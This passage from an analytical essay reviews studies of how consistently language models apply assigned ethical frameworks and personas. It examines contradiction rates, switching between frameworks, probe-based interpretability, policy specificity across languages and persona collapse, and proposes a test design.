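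With help from Gemini and human annotators, the researchers translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permissible or possible, then checked each pair of answers to the same scenario and framework for conflicts. Their published individual results add up to conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology (25%), 7 for utilitarianism (19%) and 3 for virtue ethics (8%). The overall averages printed for the last two are higher, at 22% and about 14%, and don't match the individual results.

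The highest rate, 78%, comes from seven of nine pairs in a single deontology scenario. A woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. In one wording, the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, telling the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Each ended with the question of whether "this" was morally correct, but "this" meant lying in the first and telling the truth in the second. The wordings therefore support opposite acts, and a model that answers in line with both is responding to more than a change of style.

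Some of the conflicts are also mild. Given the first wording, Llama concluded that whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences. Given the second, it concluded that one must weigh honesty against the need to protect the mother from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this pair as inconsistent because one statement describes the situation and the other imposes an obligation, but most readers would probably see two similar, hedged answers. The 78% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model reverses its verdict.

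Llama based its conclusion on consequences even when the prompt emphasized a universal duty. In a virtue scenario, a manager must decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken company policy. One version of the prompt praised mercy and another praised steadfastness. Llama replied to the first that the right decision may depend on whether the company values compassion or strict rules. A virtue ethicist would instead ask what a just and compassionate manager would do, since the company could value the wrong things. Llama did not fail to follow instructions, because the prompt never told it to judge as a virtue ethicist, but its answer shows that words such as "mercy" and "golden mean" are not always enough to produce reasoning about character.

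The low rate of contradictions for virtue ethics doesn't show that models apply it most consistently, because vague answers rarely contradict each other and a framework that permits several choices produces fewer logical conflicts. To test real personas, researchers would name the framework and ask about the same act every time.

### Switching frameworks within one answer

A single answer can also draw on several theories. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B work through 1,200 scenarios in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at the case from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, another model divided 100 points among the five theories that *MoReBench* uses.

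From one step to the next, the framework with the most points changed 55% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, and 16% to 18% of answers kept the same leading framework throughout. If the leading framework were chosen at random at each step, it would change 80% of the time, and fewer than 1% of answers would keep it throughout. So the reasoning has some continuity, but the models usually mix frameworks when they aren't told to use only one.

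Many of these switches may be small. An even split gives each framework 20 points, and the leading framework often had only about 35. If one step scores 35 for duty and 30 for consequences, and the next step reverses those scores, the change counts as a full switch. Utilitarianism led at the third step in all three models, perhaps because the instruction to consider several perspectives leads models to weigh benefits against harms.

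The check on the automated scoring is also weaker than it appears. Huang, Kwak and An report an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between the points given by the automated scorer and those given by human annotators, where 1 means identical proportions. But a scorer that ignored the text and gave each of the five frameworks 20 points would get 0.87 if the human split were 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5.

Another part of the study comes closer to ethical personas. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios, either choosing freely among five frameworks or using only the one they were assigned. The researchers tested each framework and averaged the results. When the models reasoned in steps, their accuracy was 60.8% with a free choice and 53.4% with a single framework. When they answered in free form, it was about 54% either way.

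Huang, Kwak and An conclude that confining a model to one framework removes the benefit of structured reasoning. However, they measure accuracy by agreement with the benchmarks' labels, which reflect ordinary moral judgement. A strict utilitarian should sometimes disagree with those labels, so part of the drop in accuracy could mean that the models followed their instructions. For persona prompts, it would be more useful to know how often the reasoning stayed within the assigned framework. Judging this takes careful reading, because a Kantian may describe an act's consequences to explain why they don't justify it.

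Answers that stayed with one framework seemed harder to overturn. The researchers tried three kinds of persuasion on 20 of these steady answers and on 20 that switched frameworks. The model changed its position in 68% of attempts on the steady answers and 88% on the others. Most of the difference came from arguments about consequences, which changed 8 of the 20 steady answers and 16 of the 20 others. The sample is small, and the steady answers may have concerned easier cases. But if the result holds for personas, checking their reasons before a simulated ethics debate could help predict which ones will keep their positions.

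### Whether the explanation drives the verdict

A model's explanation may fit its persona without having influenced its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons and choices of 13 models on six classic dilemmas. It sorted the reasons by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through respect for social rules, to universal principles.

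The models' reasons sounded much alike. About 86% of them fell into the top two stages of moral reasoning, compared with about 20% of people's reasons. Asking a model to respond as a moral philosopher raised the average stage from 5.20 to 5.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. Models often sound philosophical without being asked to, so a philosophical tone is weak evidence that a persona has worked.

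Reasons and choices were strongly related overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). In some models, however, lofty principles often accompanied choices that the researchers associated with a lower stage, a pattern they call moral decoupling. It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen model, both trained for reasoning.

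Assigning a stage to a choice is questionable, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz can steal a drug to save his dying wife. Someone might refuse to steal it because they fear prison or because they respect a fair system of law. A high-minded argument for obeying the law can be coherent, so some of the apparent mismatch between reasons and choices may come from the scoring. The outright contradictions that Ding and colleagues found between models' explanations and their answers to trolley problems are easier to interpret.

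Even a perfect association would not show that the reasons produced the choice, because a model can generate the choice first and then an explanation to match. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also cite earlier work in which models' step-by-step explanations misrepresented what caused their answers.

Verdicts can remain unstable even when models deliberate for longer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models judged dilemmas under three arrangements of the same prompt. Verdicts agreed across the arrangements in 37.9% of scenarios when the model rechecked its reasoning under all three, and in 76.2% when it rechecked under none. Rechecking probably didn't cause the instability, because different models tended to recheck on the same scenarios, which suggests that those scenarios were harder.

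A more direct test would change the model's reasoning and let it finish from there. In Joel's case, a researcher could take an argument that concludes Mira should tell the owner, replace the step about honesty with one about loyalty to a friend, and ask the model for a verdict. If the verdict rarely changes, the explanation probably has little effect on it. Replacing the same step with an irrelevant sentence would show how often any edit changes the verdict.

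### Looking for frameworks inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of a framework in a model's internal calculations. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict something from those numbers without changing the model. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, used probes of the form

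p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the predicted probability of one of two answers. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a state lies in that direction, the more confident the probe is in that answer.

A separate probe was trained on each of the five ETHICS sections in six open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. If a model represented only a general distinction between good and bad, a probe trained on one section should work about equally well on the others. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on deontology reached 67% accuracy on virtue items, while one trained on everyday morality reached only 51% on justice items, close to chance.

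Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that models represent the frameworks in distinct but overlapping ways. If so, a persona prompt might work by strengthening one framework's direction and weakening another's, and two models might disagree because their directions for "virtue" respond to different features of a case. But finding separate directions would not show that a model uses them to reach its verdict.

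The researchers also asked whether conflict between the probes predicts erratic answers. With p_d for the deontology probe and p_u for the utilitarian one, their conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where c is a probe's confidence, 2|p − 0.5|. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they give 0.9 and 0.45, it is 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, because the second probe is almost undecided.

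Xu and colleagues then took the scenarios in the top and bottom quarters of conflict scores and ran each one ten times at a temperature of 1.2. Answers varied more when the probes conflicted, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral 7B, 0.29 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.32 in Llama 3.3 70B. These correlations are modest, and leaving out the middle half of the scores makes them look stronger than they would be across all scenarios. Xu and colleagues also warn that difficult scenarios may cause both the conflict and the varied answers, in which case the probes would be detecting difficulty rather than a conflict between two theories.

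Their later checks found a more basic problem, which is that the probes had partly learned surface features of the sentences. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new versions were only weakly related. Pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or B but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate.

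Xu and colleagues still consider the uneven transfer between sections a sound result, arguing that surface cues would have produced uniform transfer. That argument holds only if the sections share surface cues. The deontology items consist of requests and excuses, while many justice items claim that someone deserves something. A probe that had learned the phrasing of one section could easily fail on another, even if the model did not distinguish between the theories.

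Huang, Kwak and An avoided the fixed phrasing by training probes on the models' own reasoning. Their probes predicted the mix of frameworks in each step with 17% to 22% less error than a baseline that used only the step's position. This shows that the hidden states contain information about the frameworks in the text, which is unsurprising when the model has just written it. For an ethical persona, a stronger test would be to train probes on some wordings of a case and try them on others, then alter the hidden states along the "virtue" direction. If this changed the model's verdict while the persona and the case stayed the same, it would be evidence that the direction affects the decision.

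## How persona complexity affects consistency

A longer persona prompt can make each model repeat its own verdict more reliably and still push two models further apart. Suppose two models judge whether Mira should tell the owner about Joel, using a one-paragraph care-ethics persona. Someone then adds one of two things. The first is framework detail: the judge never protects one relationship by deceiving someone in another. The second is biographical detail: the judge is Rosa, a retired police officer who once spent two years out of work. The models might answer yes at these rates:

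| Persona | Model A | Model B | Two runs of one model conflict | A and B conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 60% | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| With the added rule | 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| With Rosa's biography | 95% | 5% | 9.5% | 90.5% |

The rule settles a point that the paragraph left open, so both models move to the same answer. The biography only supplies cues, which support different answers. Model A treats Rosa's police career as a reason to report a theft, while Model B treats her unemployment as a reason to protect Joel's job.

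The last two columns show consistency across repetitions and across models. A model can also be consistent across dilemmas, by applying the same principle wherever it is relevant. If the added rule leads a model to report Joel, it should also lead the model to say that Mira may not help her sister hide a debt from her husband. A model that says yes to every question is perfectly repeatable but is not consistent in this sense. Moral robustness, the measure Costa and colleagues used, covers only consistency across repetitions.

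### From a named theory to a written-out persona

The system prompt that Ding and colleagues published for their trolley study begins "You are an ethics expert [guided by PHILOSOPHY]" and gives no further detail about the philosophy. If the philosophy is "virtue ethics", the prompt leaves it to the model whose version to apply and how to rank the virtues. The name alone isn't necessarily a weak cue, since a large model's training data probably included a lot about virtue ethics, but two models may apply different versions of it.

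Ding and colleagues also describe their utilitarian prompt as a one-sentence slogan and their virtue prompt as a set of rules, which is hard to reconcile with the printed template. If the template's slot held only the name of a theory, the two prompts were equally brief. If it held the slogan or the rules, the virtue prompt contained more detail, and any difference between the two framings could come from the theory or from the amount of explanation. The template alone doesn't show what filled the slot, so the study is poor evidence about the effect of longer prompts.

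Lee and colleagues wrote out what each persona should consider, which leaves the model less to fill in but also means the prompt's author makes some of the philosophical decisions. Their care persona follows Noddings but puts vulnerable people first, which is closer to Tronto's emphasis on need. If several models with this persona favoured the most vulnerable person, their agreement would partly reflect the author's choice between these views. Even so, the prompt doesn't settle cases such as Ana's choice between Ruth and a needier stranger.

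The five personas also differ in length, so a difference between the care ethics and utilitarianism results could come from the amount of text as well as the framework. Comparing this study with the trolley study doesn't isolate the effect of detail either, because the dilemmas, models and temperature settings all differ. Isolating it would require giving the same models a bare and a detailed version of each framework.

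Lee and colleagues tested extra instructions on models without personas. When prompts encouraged a model to consider moral principles before answering yes or no, its answers more often favoured the same outcome under both framings of a dilemma. However, some of the reduction in omission bias coincided with a shift towards choosing to act in both framings, which is just as inconsistent.

### Ethical policies at three levels of detail

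*Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a direct test of framework detail, though it is now several model generations old. It proposes that developers put an "ethical policy" in the prompt instead of training one set of values into a model. It defines a policy as a ranking of moral principles and includes policies at three levels of specificity, with Level 0 the most specific.

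One of their dilemmas concerns Monica, who did most of the work on a research project after her friend Aisha fell ill. Aisha asks to be named first author because it would help her get into a PhD programme. These are the virtue policies in Aisha's favour, slightly shortened:

| Level | Policy | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kindness matters more than honesty | Which choice is kind, and whether authorship is a question of honesty |
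| 1 | Kindness to another person matters more than professional integrity | Whether giving up first place is the kindness in question |
| 0 | Monica should be generous to Aisha rather than put her scientific integrity first | Almost nothing |

Each policy had an opposite that favoured Monica. With four dilemmas, three frameworks, three levels and two opposed policies, there were 72 combinations. Five OpenAI models answered each one six times at temperature zero, with the options in a different order each time. They could choose that the person should act, should not act, or "can't decide". The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the researchers' own, from Level 2 to Level 0:

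| Framework | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 52, 54, 50 | 69, 85, 79 | 79, 85, 88 | 54, 67, 67 | 81, 88, 88 |
| Consequentialism | 54, 52, 52 | 44, 85, 88 | 60, 85, 94 | 54, 67, 56 | 83, 100, 100 |
| Deontology | 54, 56, 54 | 77, 88, 88 | 85, 83, 88 | 81, 85, 81 | 100, 100, 100 |

More specific policies helped most models, but not GPT-3, which usually gave its default answer whatever the policy. For the other four models, the average gain from Level 2 to Level 0 was 24 points for consequentialism, 9 for virtue ethics and 3 for deontology. Nearly all of the gain came between Level 2 and Level 1, and Rao and colleagues suggest that Level 1 may be best for language models.

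Two models' scores also put bounds on how often they disagreed. Under the Level 0 consequentialist policies, GPT-4 always matched the researchers' answer and text-davinci-003 matched it 94% of the time, so the two disagreed 6% of the time. Under the Level 2 policies, their scores were 83% and 60%, so they must have disagreed at least 23% of the time. The extra detail therefore did not bring this pair closer together.

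This is weaker support for long ethical personas than it seems. A Level 0 policy comes close to stating the verdict, as Monica's case shows, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that applying one takes little ethical reasoning. The models agreed because whoever wrote the policy had already made the decision. A persona's author can't decide every case in advance, because they don't know which cases will come up.

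The framework labels may also mislead. One "consequentialist" policy is that gain should be proportionate to effort, a principle of desert that many consequentialists would reject. Each framework also includes policies that lead to opposite verdicts, so the experiment compares rankings of principles rather than whole theories.

Much of the 24-point gain for consequentialism comes from one dilemma. Rajesh, a teacher who eats meat, can rent a house near his school, but he would have to eat meat there in secret because his neighbours are strict vegetarians. According to the researchers, a Level 2 policy of minimizing inequalities means he should take the house, and a policy of maximizing everyone's benefits equally means he should refuse. It is hard to see how either answer follows from its policy. The two text-davinci models matched these answers only 8% of the time, far below the 50% expected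 from random guessing, so they probably interpreted the policies the opposite way. Without this dilemma, the gain falls to about 10 points.

Rajesh's case also shows that a specific policy can leave the disputed point unresolved. In one Level 0 policy, he wants to show compassion for his neighbours' beliefs, and the researchers' answer is that he should refuse the house. GPT-4 replied that he could accept it, eat meat at home and still respect those beliefs. Rao and colleagues treat this as a gap in the model's cultural understanding. It could also be a defensible reading, because the policy doesn't specify whether secretly breaking the neighbours' rule wrongs them. A clarification test would have to add a sentence that addresses that question.

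People found the task difficult too. Five annotators each matched the researchers' answers in only 45 to 51 of the 72 combinations. Under the researchers' definitions, the answer should be "can't decide" when a policy is ambiguous, yet none of their 72 answers is "can't decide". A high score may therefore mean that a model shares the researchers' interpretation of a vague principle.

### The same policies in seven languages

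Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, machine-translated the dilemmas and policies into six languages and tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Lower levels, meaning more specific policies, did slightly better on average. GPT-4's results were less simple:

| Policy | English | Spanish | Russian | Arabic | Swahili | Chinese | Hindi |
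|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 88% | 83% | 81% | 73% | 73% | 68% | 58% |
| Level 1 | 96% | 92% | 96% | 84% | 75% | 80% | 69% |
| Level 0 | 96% | 91% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 62% | 61% |

Policies at the middle level of specificity did best or tied for best in every language, and the most specific policies did worst in Chinese and Swahili. Perhaps the translation software made more errors on longer, more specific sentences. Agarwal and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back into English, which can miss unnatural phrasing.

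The level mattered less for the other two models. Llama 2 gained about ten points from specific policies in English and Russian, nine in Spanish and almost nothing in Hindi or Swahili. ChatGPT's English score rose only from 57% to 60%. Its overall English score was 59%, compared with 68% in the 2023 study of the same dilemmas. That gap between the two tests is larger than the effect of the level.

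The results by framework are harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues write that models mostly excelled with Level 2 consequentialist policies, but in the 2023 study those policies produced the lowest scores for most models. The benefit of a specific policy therefore seems to depend on the model, the language and the particular sentence, so expecting a fixed gain for each framework would be unwise.

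### Virtual executives with four kinds of persona

Research on richer personas has mostly used facts about people instead of ethical theories. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) built four personas for each of 25 real chief executives from drug and biotechnology companies. The first had only demographic and career details. The second had the executive's speeches, interviews and news coverage. The third had demographic details plus scores from 0 to 10 for concern about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which software calculated from those texts. The fourth combined the scores with the texts.

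All the personas then completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The version with scores but no texts matched the supplied scores best, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.67 for every foundation except authority (0.18). Adding the texts weakened the match, lowering the correlation from 0.64 to 0.35 for fairness and from 0.67 to 0.58 for purity. With 25 executives, any single drop could be due to chance. The versions without scores showed little consistent match.

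Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that the texts added noise. But the real executives never took the questionnaire, so the test shows only how well a persona reproduced the numbers in its prompt. A persona given an executive's speeches might have departed from the software's score because the speeches gave a better picture of the person. The result does suggest that a short, explicit statement of what matters to the judge can have less effect when the prompt also contains a large amount of less direct evidence. Ten pages about Rosa's life could weaken a care-ethics rule in the same way.

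The researchers then gave 181 executives the scores-only persona and six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save many. Each persona had to use a single score per dilemma in one condition and could use all five in the other. Over five runs, the relationships between scores and verdicts varied less when the personas used all five, which the researchers count in favour of a fuller profile.

But the steadier relationships were also weaker. Differences in moral concerns explained 0.3% to 1.5% of the variance in the verdicts, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% when personas used one score at a time. A persona that barely affects the verdict will look stable across runs, so stability is useful only alongside evidence that the persona changes the answer when it should.

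### Many attributes, similar answers

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mostly small or medium-sized models for "persona collapse", in which a model gives similar answers when playing different people. The study gave the models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics, hobbies and medical history. One part used 131 moral scenarios from *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, each with a five-point rating scale.

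To measure how much of the scale a model used, they calculated

E = 1 / (sum of p²)

where p is the share of personas choosing each rating. E is 1 if every persona gives the same rating and 5 if all five ratings are equally common. If 90% choose one rating and 10% another, it is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. That was the average for Qwen3-4B, which gave all 1,144 personas the same rating on 17 of the scenarios. Qwen3-32B averaged 1.83 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.99.

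A low value may be correct, because nearly everyone might agree about an easy scenario, and this part of the study had no human answers for comparison. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role play, had the highest value at 4.27, but political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral ratings. Much of the variety may therefore have come from chance or minor attributes, so a high value doesn't prove success.

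The models also relied on different attributes. Xiao and colleagues compared the influence of politics, gender, country and social class. For Qwen3-4B, social class accounted for 59% of what these four explained together, while in the other models no attribute accounted for more than 41%. The four together explained little, so this is modest evidence for the worry about Rosa's biography, that models given the same facts may weigh them differently.

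The models that followed their personas most closely on a personality questionnaire produced caricatures. Qwen3-32B separated personas with high and low levels of a trait by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. Psychologists regard a difference of 2 between human groups as huge. An ethical persona described as "deeply compassionate" might likewise become a caricature, never accepting that a painful truth can be the kinder choice.

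### Answering for a type of person

People who share a profile still disagree, but a detailed persona can erase that disagreement from a model's answers. Suchecki and Florès measured this in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), using 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. They gave 31 facts about each respondent, including 21 statements of personal values, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then asked the models 15 of the survey's questions about subjects such as immigration, religion and climate change.

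The variance that the 31 facts could predict in each group's answers, divided by the total variance of the human answers, was 0.19 for the people themselves, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini. The facts therefore predicted 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the models' answers as in those of the people they described. The models tended to give the typical answer for a profile, and their answers correlated only weakly with those of the matching individual (0.26 and 0.28).

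Repeating the prompt did not restore the variety missing from the model's answers. On the same scale, about 0.81 of the variance in human answers was unrelated to the 31 facts in the profile, and GPT-5-mini's variation between runs was only 12% as large. Some of this unexplained human variance is measurement error or passing mood, but much of it presumably comes from experiences and opinions that the profile leaves out. A consistent model can therefore be a poor guide to how much real people with the same background would disagree.

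Suchecki and Florès also found that personal values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers, more than half in Gemini's and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The values always came last in the persona, just before the question, which may have increased their influence. When the researchers removed the most influential fact for each question, the second most influential took its place in 13 of the 15 cases. A persona with 31 facts may therefore work much like one with a few, and adding another could change nothing or displace a fact that the persona's writer cared about.

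### Traits that the prompt never mentioned

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, compared types of biographical detail. Five open models played personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics while they answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted. The score below is an entropy, where 0 means that the model always expressed the assigned trait in the same way and 1 means that its answers were evenly spread:

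| Model | Happiness | Occupation | Personality | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Every model was less consistent with political personas, which combined two traits, than with personality personas, which combined five. The number of traits therefore doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason is that neutral answers counted as inconsistent, and a question about favourite music is unlikely to bring out a persona's politics. Consistency was higher in structured tasks and with more context. This suggests that, for ethical personas, wording the case clearly may improve consistency as much as describing the persona at greater length.

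Some personas also produced consistent traits that the prompt hadn't assigned. When the prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B only an occupation, its answers were about as consistent in expressing happiness or sadness (entropy 0.05) as when the prompt assigned a mood. Reusens and colleagues attribute such effects to stereotypes and to the models' defaults. Describing a care ethicist as a nurse may likewise add assumptions about temperament or respect for authority, which could affect the verdict even though care ethics doesn't require them.

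### When greater consistency is a fault

Suppose expert care ethicists read Joel's case and conclude that Mira may either tell the owner or keep quiet while she helps Joel repay the money. Five models split over what she should do when given a short persona, but all five tell her to keep quiet in every run when the persona describes a gentle social worker who has spent her life helping people in debt. The models agree because they share an idea of what gentle social workers do. The longer persona therefore scores better on the usual measures, even though care ethics still permits both choices.

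An ethics teacher who used this persona would lead students to think that care ethics requires silence. If a board consulted a simulated ethics panel, the care ethicist would always take the same side, and the board would mistake a stereotype for a settled position in care ethics.

Changing the biography while keeping the ethical instructions fixed would show whether the models' agreement depends on the biography. If they switch to reporting Joel when the social worker becomes a shopkeeper, their earlier agreement came from the biography. Allowing the answer "either choice is permissible" would also let a model answer consistently in every run without inventing a requirement.

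A rule can also settle a question that the theory leaves open, as in the care persona of Lee and colleagues. Readers can see the rule and object to it, whereas a biography influences answers through associations that its author may not have intended and that may vary from model to model.

### Which kinds of detail researchers have tested

Evidence about ethical frameworks comes mainly from the two older studies of short policies. The recent studies of long personas used demographic facts, personality traits or moral scores:

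| Study | Kind of detail | Ethical frameworks? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues | Specificity of a moral policy | Yes, as rankings of principles | Match with the researchers' verdicts |
| Garzon-Vico and colleagues | Demographics, texts and moral scores | No | Match with the scores, and stability over five runs |
| Xiao and colleagues | 26 personal attributes | No | Variety across personas |
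| Suchecki and Florès | 31 facts and values, with some removed | No | Predictability of answers, and variation between runs |
| Reusens and colleagues | Four types of trait | No | Steadiness of a trait across answers |

None of these studies varied framework detail and biographical detail separately while measuring how often models given the same ethical persona gave conflicting verdicts. An experiment could do so by combining three versions of a framework (its name, a paragraph, and a paragraph with a ranking of its principles) with three biographical conditions (no biography, one relevant to the case, and an irrelevant one). Some prompts should also include neutral text of the same length as the added framework detail, to test whether length alone has an effect.

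With nine prompts, five models, 20 dilemmas and 20 runs, each framework would need 18,000 answers, plus those for the neutral text. At the price Lee and colleagues paid for a small model, that would cost under $10. Experts would first sort the dilemmas into those the framework settles and those it leaves open. On the settled ones, a better persona should make the models converge on the experts' verdict. If a biography makes the models agree just as strongly on the open ones, that is a warning sign that it adds consistency the framework doesn't support.
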